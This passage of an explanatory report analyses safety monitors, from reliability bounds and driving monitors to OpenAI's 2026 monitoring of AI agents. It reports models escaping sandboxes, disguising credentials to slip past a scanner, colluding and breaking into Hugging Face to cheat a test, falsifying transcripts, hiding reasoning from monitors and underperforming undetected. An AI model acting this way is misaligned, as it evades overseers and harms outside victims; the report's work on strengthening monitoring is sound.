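For every condition in which the complex function will operate, designers must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can then keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. They must also prevent rapid switching between the two functions at the threshold. The recovery function can be crude. In an example from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area ends its flight so that it cannot reach a populated area.

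One aim of the standard is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification. This would be unsafe if the upgrade made the monitor less effective, as happened when Terrosi and colleagues trained the driver of a simulated car further and left its monitor unchanged. An upgrade therefore needs new evidence about the monitor unless the monitor switches in time for everything the new version might do.

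### Multiplying by the chance that the monitor is imperfect

Even after a proof, some doubt remains about whether a monitor's design is free of faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to include that doubt in a reliability calculation. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was faultless. The hard-wired backup was so much simpler that such a claim might have been possible.

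Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail through a fault in its design, however long it operates. Let p_A be the PFD of the complex component A, and p_B the probability that the simple component B is imperfect. Then:

probability of harm on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Harm occurs only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would prevent it. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of harm on a given demand is then the probability that A fails on that demand and B is imperfect. They can calculate this by multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's perfection does not vary between demands. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail but does not change whether B is perfect. Multiplying two PFDs is wrong because a hard demand can make two imperfect components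 fail together.

If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This is an average. B has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, meaning that its design never lets harm through. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases B has a fault, and harm could follow on as many as 1 in 1,000 demands. Every copy of B would have the same fault, so a company that installed B at 100 sites would be exposed at all of them.

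The argument also works when A is a primary system and B is its monitor. Then p_A is the chance that the primary system creates a hazard by mishandling a situation. Littlewood and Rushby apply the argument to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor raises an alarm, other equipment ignores the faulty system's output, and something else takes over its job.

They consider values of p_B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software. But they acknowledge that nobody has experience assigning such figures, so they use the most cautious value in their example. If B fails even once in its final tests, it is not perfect, and the developers have to replace it.

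Perfection in this sense concerns only design. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, which they expect to be better understood and to contribute less. That expectation does not hold for every monitor. The yearly-tested trip described earlier had a PFD of 0.0088 from hidden hardware faults alone, almost as large as a p_B of 0.01. A proof of the trip's logic would not have helped at Buncefield, where the padlock was missing.

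### Doubts that affect both numbers

Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared mechanisms and shared requirements are reasons to link these doubts, but that hard demands are not.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the requirements are right. If they are right, p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01. If they are wrong, p_A is 0.1 and p_B is 1, because B is certain to be imperfect. The assessor's average estimates are then 0.0109 for p_A and 0.109 for p_B, and multiplying them gives 0.0012. The correct method is to multiply p_A by p_B within each case and then average the results, which gives 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.010. Multiplying the averages makes the system look more than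 eight times safer than the assessor has reason to believe.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting the shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assuming that the system always fails if they turn out to be justified:

probability of harm on a demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the assessor's average estimates if no shared fault exists. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the total is about 2×10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so C can set the limit for the whole system.

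Littlewood and Povyakalo found another method, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁸. This holds even if the doubts are linked. But it leaves a 15 per cent chance that the PFD is higher, and it doesn't show how much higher.

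### When the specification is wrong

A proof compares a program with its specification, so it cannot reveal that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped. The crew found that the tanks feeding those engines were empty and the tanks for the other two were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. They declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

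Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks, and whichever was healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one that the system selected as healthier could calculate the right commands but not send them.

A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could produce a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this may have been meant to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had better data. The rule for judging a computer's health was wrong, and the mistake affected both fuel control and the warning. A proof that each program followed its requirements would not have found the mistake. The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

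Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions that matter to the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank holds, instead of the detailed requirements of one component. Engineers can take these conditions from the safety case. If they write them in a formal language, software tools can generate a monitor that provably checks them, but the engineers still have to choose the right conditions.

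### Proving that a monitor will not intervene without cause

The bound on p_A × p_B covers only missed hazards. B can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong, even if A works correctly, so a reliable A does not reduce that risk. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate it separately, as the probability that B has such a fault, times how often the fault would make B intervene, times the harm from each intervention.

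Needless interventions can be much more frequent than failures to act. A system that has to act once in ten years and fails on 2×10⁻⁵ of demands lets harm through 2×10⁻⁶ times a year on average. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault that makes it act without cause once in ten years, the expected number of needless interventions is 0.001 a year, 500 times the number of failures to act. This may be acceptable for a reactor if each intervention stops production for only a day, but not for a car that brakes hard in fast traffic.

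*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, addresses false alarms in automated driving. A commander plans the car's path, and a monitor separately calculates the free space around the car. A checker passes the path to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely within that free space. If the monitor's estimate of the free space is less precise than the commander's, the checker may reject a safe path. To prevent this, the monitor sends its free space to the commander, which plans within the area that both have calculated to be free.

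Mehmed and colleagues used k-induction to prove that this works in an abstract model. The method shows that a property holds for the first *k* states of the system, and that whenever it has held for *k* states in a row, it also holds in the next one. The property therefore holds throughout a run of any length. An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a laptop checked the proof in seconds.

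They proved that while the commander works, the car follows the same path as an ideal system unless the monitor is faulty. A faulty monitor may leave the car without a path, in which case a backup takes over, or it may make the car follow a different path that the checker accepts.

The proof has several assumptions:

- Only one of the three parts fails at a time, and their failures are independent.
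- The checker can fail only by passing on no path.
- When the commander and the monitor both work, the commander can always find a path that suits both.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, because the model defines a working commander as one whose path the checker would accept. Designers of a real car would have to show that their planner meets this definition. The model also represents roads, pedestrians and sensor errors only as abstract labels.

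Sending information from the monitor to the commander also creates a connection that could spread a fault. Mehmed and colleagues argue that this connection is safe because the monitor can only reduce the area in which the commander plans. A faulty monitor could make the ride less comfortable or stop the car, but could not lead a working commander to choose an unsafe path.

The proof does not cover missed hazards, so an engineer who used it with Littlewood and Rushby's bound would still need evidence that the monitor identifies free space correctly.

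### Making the primary system supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues want a self-driving car's monitor to be verifiable, honest and sound, but they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three. A monitor must be small to be verifiable. "Honest" means that it intervenes only when necessary, and "sound" means that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions. In their view, a monitor that intervenes whenever necessary, and only then, needs a correct picture of the road, which requires complex perception.

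Snow, for example, makes it hard to keep a monitor simple. A laser scanner measures distance from reflections, including those from snowflakes. A simple monitor that ignores scattered reflections may overlook a motorcycle, but one that reacts to them brakes for snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

Their alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult part to the main driving system. Whenever that system proposes to continue, it must supply a certificate containing laser readings that together show a clear path. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the driving system cannot forge one. The monitor only checks that the readings cover the lane without wide gaps. If the driving system misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and omits its reflections, this leaves a gap in the readings and the monitor rejects the certificate.

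Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear and rejected it when the driving system had wrongly removed the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, while the driving system had 2,231.

The monitor's limits were also clear. With one setting, it could rule out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance used for 70 miles per hour. That is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The monitor could not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it could miss thin horizontal objects, such as the arm of a parking barrier, that fell between the scanner's rows.

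Chow and colleagues call the monitor only "potentially verifiable" and did not prove it correct. Even a proof would have to assume that the scanner, the brakes and the low-level controls work.

The method was less convincing for lane markings, which are a convention rather than physical obstacles. A second monitor checked that the proposed lane lines were parallel and matched the camera image, and it rejected a correct line because the paint had faded. The researchers then required laser readings to show that the lines lay on the ground, so that a bright reflection on a concrete barrier would not be mistaken for a lane marking. But finding the ground was too complex for the monitor, so it had to accept the driving system's estimate of where the ground was.

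### Checks on actions and the perception behind them

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, distinguish between checking an action and perceiving the world. Given the positions and speeds of everything nearby, a monitor can calculate whether a proposed manoeuvre would cause a collision. Engineers can specify and verify this calculation, as they can the braking rule. But the data comes from a perception system that learned from examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can give strong assurance that such a system is accurate. Checks on actions are therefore easier to assure than perception, but the assurance holds only if the perception data is correct.

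Critics can reply that verifying a simple monitor assures the part that seldom goes wrong. Chow and colleagues consider perception more complicated and error-prone than control in self-driving cars. In the Tempe crash, a flawless check that relied on the same late prediction as Uber's software would have had no basis for stopping the car any sooner. If 30 per cent of a driving system's dangerous mistakes came from perception it shared with its monitor, the monitor's PFD could not be below 0.3, even if its code were proved correct.

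Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a check based on unassured perception does not give full assurance. One of their answers is to give the monitor its own simple sensor and a narrow task, as in automatic emergency braking. Engineers might then provide strong assurance for a limited hazard, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Such a monitor may brake too hard or unnecessarily, and it does not protect against other hazards.

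To make emergency braking less frequent, the proposal would add another safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the intermediate system, which uses a different learned model, might treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early. The intermediate system does not have to guarantee safety, because the emergency brake remains as a backup. The proposal would also allow several emergency systems for different conditions, and a selector to choose among them. But the selector would probably need machine learning, so a mistake by a learned component could switch off the monitor that the situation required.

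The critics are right that verified checks on actions do not make a self-driving car safe in general. But Bloomfield and Rushby are also right, more narrowly, that an engineer can make a strong case for a monitor with its own simple sensor and a precisely defined hazard, as long as nobody extends the claim to hazards the sensor cannot detect.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some hazards are too complicated for a simple check, so developers train a monitor to recognise them. The argument from possible perfection is of little use for such monitors. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that failures of learned models are so easy to find that nobody can expect a perfect one. They also point out that a model's error rate, weighted by how often each input comes up in use, is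 the same quantity as a PFD. Developers therefore have to measure how often their learned monitors fail.

Counting detected errors is not enough, because errors differ in how much harm they do. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. Each compares scores for the safety of what follows a prediction, or for the progress of the system's work, averaged over the situations the system will meet:

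- safety gained = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- hazard remaining = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- availability lost = work done without the monitor − work done with it

Safety gained and hazard remaining add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. Safety gained can be negative, since a monitor's intervention can make a system more dangerous.

Suppose a camera system misreads 100 of 1,000 images, and its monitor flags 70 of those errors and 45 correct readings. If every error is equally harmful and every false alarm loses one unit of work, the safety gained per image is 0.07, the remaining hazard is 0.03 and the availability lost is 0.045.

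Now suppose that 10 of the errors are missed pedestrians and the other 90 do a tenth as much harm each. The total hazard falls to 0.019. If the 70 per cent of errors that the monitor detects are all minor, the safety gained is 0.007, only 37 per cent of the total hazard, and the hazard remaining is 0.012.

To use these measures, developers must state how harmful they consider each kind of error. Guerin and colleagues found that many evaluations do not state this assumption, and classification studies most often treat all errors as equally serious. Like a measured PFD, the results apply only to the monitor, model and operating conditions tested.

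The mix of cases also matters. In Yang's 2026 tests, an older version of one LLM judge missed far fewer hazardous actions than the newer version, with what looks like a modest loss of availability.

However, more than half of the test actions were hazardous. Consider an agent that takes a million actions a year, 100 of them hazardous. If both versions were tested on the same actions and their error rates stayed the same in use, the newer judge would miss about 17 hazardous actions and flag about 11,000 harmless ones. The older judge would miss about 4 and flag about 200,000.

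## Monitors around language models and AI agents

People cannot review every flag from a monitor that flags 200,000 harmless actions a year, so developers build monitors in stages. A detector that needs little computing power checks every action and passes suspicious ones to slower detectors that need more. People review only the actions that these later detectors still flag. OpenAI announced such a system in August 2026, a month after agents it was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

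### OpenAI's design of August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. First, activation classifiers examine the model's internal computations at every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. When they detect a possible problem, they pass it to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators read the agent's actions, any available written reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

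Human responders are the last step in OpenAI's monitoring process. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The first half-hour starts when the system raises the concern, which may be some time after the agent acted. Anyone relying on this monitor should therefore allow time for the classifiers and investigators to work, then up to an hour for the alert and the decision, and then time to stop the run.

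The default is at least as important as the deadline. Staff have to show that an alarm is false before the work can continue. If they instead had to show that an alarm was real before stopping the work, an ambiguous alarm would leave the agent running.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On 7 August, the company decided that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot by type of work.

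Monitoring in stages reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. The agent in the earlier example takes a million actions a year, 100 of them hazardous. Suppose the classifiers flag 95 of the hazardous actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and the investigators then confirm 90 of the 95 and dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags. Staff receive 190 alarms a year instead of about 10,000, and nearly half are real, but the two stages miss five hazardous actions each.

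The announcement suggests that the investigators see only what the classifiers escalate. If so, an alarm requires a signal from every stage, as in a trip that acts only when both sensors signal, and the investigators are not a second layer of protection. The classifiers read internal numbers and the investigators read text, so they may well miss different cases. That difference helps to remove false alarms but cannot recover anything the classifiers missed.

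### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review each session only after it had ended and send suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Such a review comes too late for an agent that works alone for days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

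In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask for results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Pausing the model after it posted could not have made the method secret again.

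In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss such sequences, even if it judges each action well.

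OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory, meaning everything it has done so far in the session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The August system applies the same idea to training and testing, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a version for customers.

These monitors differ mainly in when they run checks and who decides what happens next. The table includes auto-review, a blocking monitor in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It uses a second model to check commands that need extra permissions.

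| OpenAI monitor | When it checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Session review (March 2026) | After the session ends | A person reviews the case |
| Auto-review in Codex | Before a command runs | The command does not run, or the user must confirm it |
| Trajectory monitor (July 2026) | During the session | The session pauses and the user decides |
| Research monitor (August 2026) | During the run | Staff receive an alert and can pause the run |
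| Customer monitor for Astra (September 2026) | During the task | The task pauses for the user to review, or simply stops if the customer's own software is calling the model |

The customer version stops work without waiting for OpenAI's staff, so it can act faster than the research version, but its false alarms disrupt customers. OpenAI expects it to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

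### What the published figures measure

OpenAI's August announcement gives the research monitor's deadlines and cost but no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The company did test the July trajectory monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

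That result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, and it chose them from the failures that had prompted the new safeguards, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replay. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but it still counts as a miss in any estimate of the monitor's PFD because the monitor did not stop it.

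OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports much larger numbers. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees and had both Sol and Astra produce the next turn of each, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

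| Flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Grade 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Grade 4 | 0 | 0 |

These are counts of flags, so they depend on the monitor as well as on the model. OpenAI interprets the drop from 73 to 34 as better behaviour. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less. If every flag was correct, and the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly.

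Other tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real, because they measured what the models did. When OpenAI planted a decoy target beside some nearly impossible hacking tasks, Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. After auto-review had refused a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These figures also come from OpenAI, the models' developer.

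Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited it more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning included suspicions of being tested in at least 41 per cent of samples, so it did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

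Grade 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, it has only appeared as a false alarm or in artificial cases designed to check the monitor. This is to be expected of an alarm for a very rare event, but it means that staff have never handled a real case. The artificial cases serve as proof tests, and they are worth using to test the people who answer the alarm as well as the software.

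### When the reasoning reveals less

Monitors can work much better when they can read a model's chain of thought. Blockchain News reports that in research from 2025, monitors caught 95 per cent of misbehaviour when they could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when they saw only the final output. It does not name the study, so the figures are only a rough guide. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed ways to measure this advantage and warned that larger models or changes in training might erode it.

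OpenAI measured three kinds of monitor on Astra by their recall, the share of misbehaviour they catch. One reads only the model's reasoning, another reads only its actions and outputs, and a full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in production, reads both. The system card reports a substantial fall in how much Astra's reasoning reveals. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further passage saying that full-context monitoring also works significantly less well on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

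The news site Forkast reports that in the most hostile case, when OpenAI told Astra to evade oversight, the recall of the monitor that read only Astra's reasoning fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 11 per cent. It also reports that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. These are second-hand reports of the developer's own tests. Forkast links the change to Astra's architecture, but OpenAI is fairly sure that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

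The recall of 11 per cent comes from a model instructed to hide, and the deployed system also reads actions, so the figure does not give that system's miss rate. How much the weaker reasoning matters depends on the hazard. A monitor can recognise the deletion of a database from the command alone, but it can hardly tell from actions whether a model did badly on a safety test by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform without its monitors detecting it.

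Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so there may be nothing for a monitor to read. OpenAI has no plans to offer that mode to customers. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless accepts that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

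Activation classifiers might be less affected, because they do not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI says it is investigating such methods as alternatives. But in the August design, the investigators that decide whether to call a person still read the reasoning. If the next models reveal even less in their reasoning, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

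### The Hugging Face incident as a record of alerts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

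OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat on it.

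The table follows the account that OpenAI gave in its technical report of 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI did not yet grasp what this meant for containment |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
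| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI shut the service down, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | No alert listed, although agents were on the internet again by 00:06 | None |
| 11–13 July | No alert listed at OpenAI while agents broke into Hugging Face | None at OpenAI |
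| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | At 12:03 a security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets occurred at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came more than eight days later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on their servers.

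### Three different failures

One failure was that nobody had switched the relevant monitor on. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. How good the monitor was made no difference. With *k* for the share of demands that occur where the monitor is running, and *m* for its miss rate there:

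PFD = (1 − k) + k × m

If a monitor misses 5 per cent of the hazards that arise where it is running, and 10 per cent of all hazards arise where it is not, its PFD is 0.145. Halving the miss rate lowers the PFD only to about 0.12. Extending the monitor to cover 99 per cent of hazards instead lowers it to about 0.06.

A monitor's coverage should be measured by the share of hazards it covers rather than the share of computing work. Hazards are especially likely to begin in hacking tests run with the usual restraints removed. If these tests accounted for 2 per cent of an organisation's runs but half of its hazards, a monitor covering only the other 98 per cent of runs would have a PFD of at least 0.5.

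The second failure was in the response. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the alert was correct and responders identified the message board, but they let the run continue. The response on 5 July was much stronger, but responders treated the event as a break-in to one service. The OpenAI staff leading that response did not appreciate that agents were communicating, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon made another.

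Hacking activity is normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have seemed harmless once staff traced it to ExploitGym. The new rule on pausing would have helped only if staff understood that knowing which agent caused an alert does not make it a false alarm.

In the third failure, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards. ExploitGym measures the most a model can do, so OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and with models less inclined to refuse. The agents also lacked the instructions and auto-review that customers' agents have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup and instructions could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It called both results preliminary.

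Disabling anything that would have stopped the agents from attempting the test was reasonable. The same reasoning does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts people, because it does not affect the score unless somebody has to intervene. OpenAI later ran its decoy test with safeguards in observation-only mode, which shows that testers can measure and monitor at the same time. A model that knows about the monitor might still behave differently, so testers may want to avoid mentioning it.

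### Would the new system have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is counterfactual, and OpenAI is assessing its own system. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside METR's task.

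Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face's secrets first leaked, and were exchanging messages again that afternoon. A monitor that detected either event would have given ample warning. One that detected nothing until an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July would still have given warning about 19 hours before the leak and 30 hours before the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server.

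It is harder to judge whether the monitor would have recognised the activity. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the present system includes those improvements, its success on the July records shows that it can detect a repetition, but not that it would have detected the first occurrence. OpenAI also does not say how many other alerts the system would have raised among the tens of thousands of agents running that week.

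The July agents' reasoning was also unusually easy to read. OpenAI describes it as highly explicit, even about attempts to deceive the software that graded the agents. Astra's reasoning reveals less, so a good result on the July records may not hold for Astra.

Finally, an alert to staff prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The alert on 27 June gave two weeks' warning, and nobody used it. On 19 July, responders took over five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs, and the agents read 956 stored secrets in that time. If the new half-hour rule had applied from the moment of that alert, staff should have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Even with the slower response, a day's warning would have been enough if someone had decided to stop the run.

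### Was the monitoring a single point of failure?

From 8 July, the agents were outside their sandboxes, and only OpenAI's detection and response could keep them from breaking into other companies' systems. This monitoring was a single point of failure, and it failed. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own safeguard, but it worked only after the agents had broken in. It is uncertain how much that safeguard helped end the incident, because METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons it could not determine.

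The hazard was too likely to count as a second, independent failure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and the agents seldom gave up. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May. An aircraft designer would assign a condition this likely a probability of 1 and assess only whether the monitor works.

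The test settings also came close to being a single cause of both the hazard and the loss of protection, because they made the models more ready to attack and removed the classifiers and auto-review that might have stopped them. Multiplying the chance of misbehaviour by the miss rate of those safeguards would have made no sense, because the test was set up to run without them. The remedy is a monitor that the people configuring a test cannot switch off along with the other safeguards.

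The August system removes the largest gap by covering all such tests, but it is still not fully independent of the agents it watches, because it relies on records of what they did. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI found that no such attempt had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be right if the monitors read a different record from the one METR had, and anyone assessing the system should check whether they do. On 19 July, the secrets that agents read included credentials for the security monitoring tool. Agents might have been able to use these to stop the tool from detecting their activity just after it had raised the alarm.

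A gap in coverage is easy to miss because an unmonitored run produces no alerts, just like a well-behaved one. OpenAI is adding decoys that should trigger an alarm and automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. A simpler check, comparing the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones, would have exposed July's gap before any agent misbehaved.

The monitor can also do harm by stopping legitimate work or leaving it half finished. For OpenAI's own experiments, the harm is mostly cost and delay. It may be more serious for a customer whose security team loses its agent during an attack.

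In August, OpenAI was working on software that would automatically end a test if staff did not respond to a page within a short time. Until that software is in place, the agent keeps running if nobody answers.

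## What standards and developers' rules ask of monitors around AI

OpenAI decided for itself which test runs to monitor and how fast staff should respond to an alert. A company that builds AI into a machine, a car or an aircraft has less freedom, because regulators and customers in those industries have long expected evidence that a safety function works. The rules for general-purpose models are newer, and none of the main ones sets a numerical reliability target for monitors.

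### When a conventional monitor carries the requirement

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, the engineering of systems that must act to prevent harm. It is a technical report, so it gives advice and sets no requirements. It classifies each use of AI by how closely it is tied to the safety function. A learned component may perform the safety function, or it may only affect it from outside, for example by creating more situations in which the function must act. If engineers have separated the two well enough that the component cannot affect the safety function, they have much less to prove about the component.

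In 2025 the same bodies were drafting a successor, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, but companies have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

Suppose a learned controller moves a robot arm, and a separate monitor cuts the motor's power if the arm exceeds a set speed near a person. Engineers can build the monitor from conventional parts to IEC 61508, with a calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD), a dependent-failure analysis, proof tests and a procedure for changes. If the controller cannot interfere with the monitor, the engineers do not have to show that the controller is safe.

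The engineers must know, or assume, how often the controller exceeds the limit. If the company tolerates one injury in 10,000 years and the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 in 1,000, the controller may exceed the limit only once in ten years. Nobody can guarantee that a learned controller will stay within that rate. The engineers can instead assume that the controller is always about to exceed the limit, and judge the monitor by its dangerous failures per hour. One injury in 10,000 years allows about 1.1×10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3, whereas a PFD of 1 in 1,000 requires only SIL 2. The company pays for a better monitor, but it can then replace the controller without repeating the calculation.

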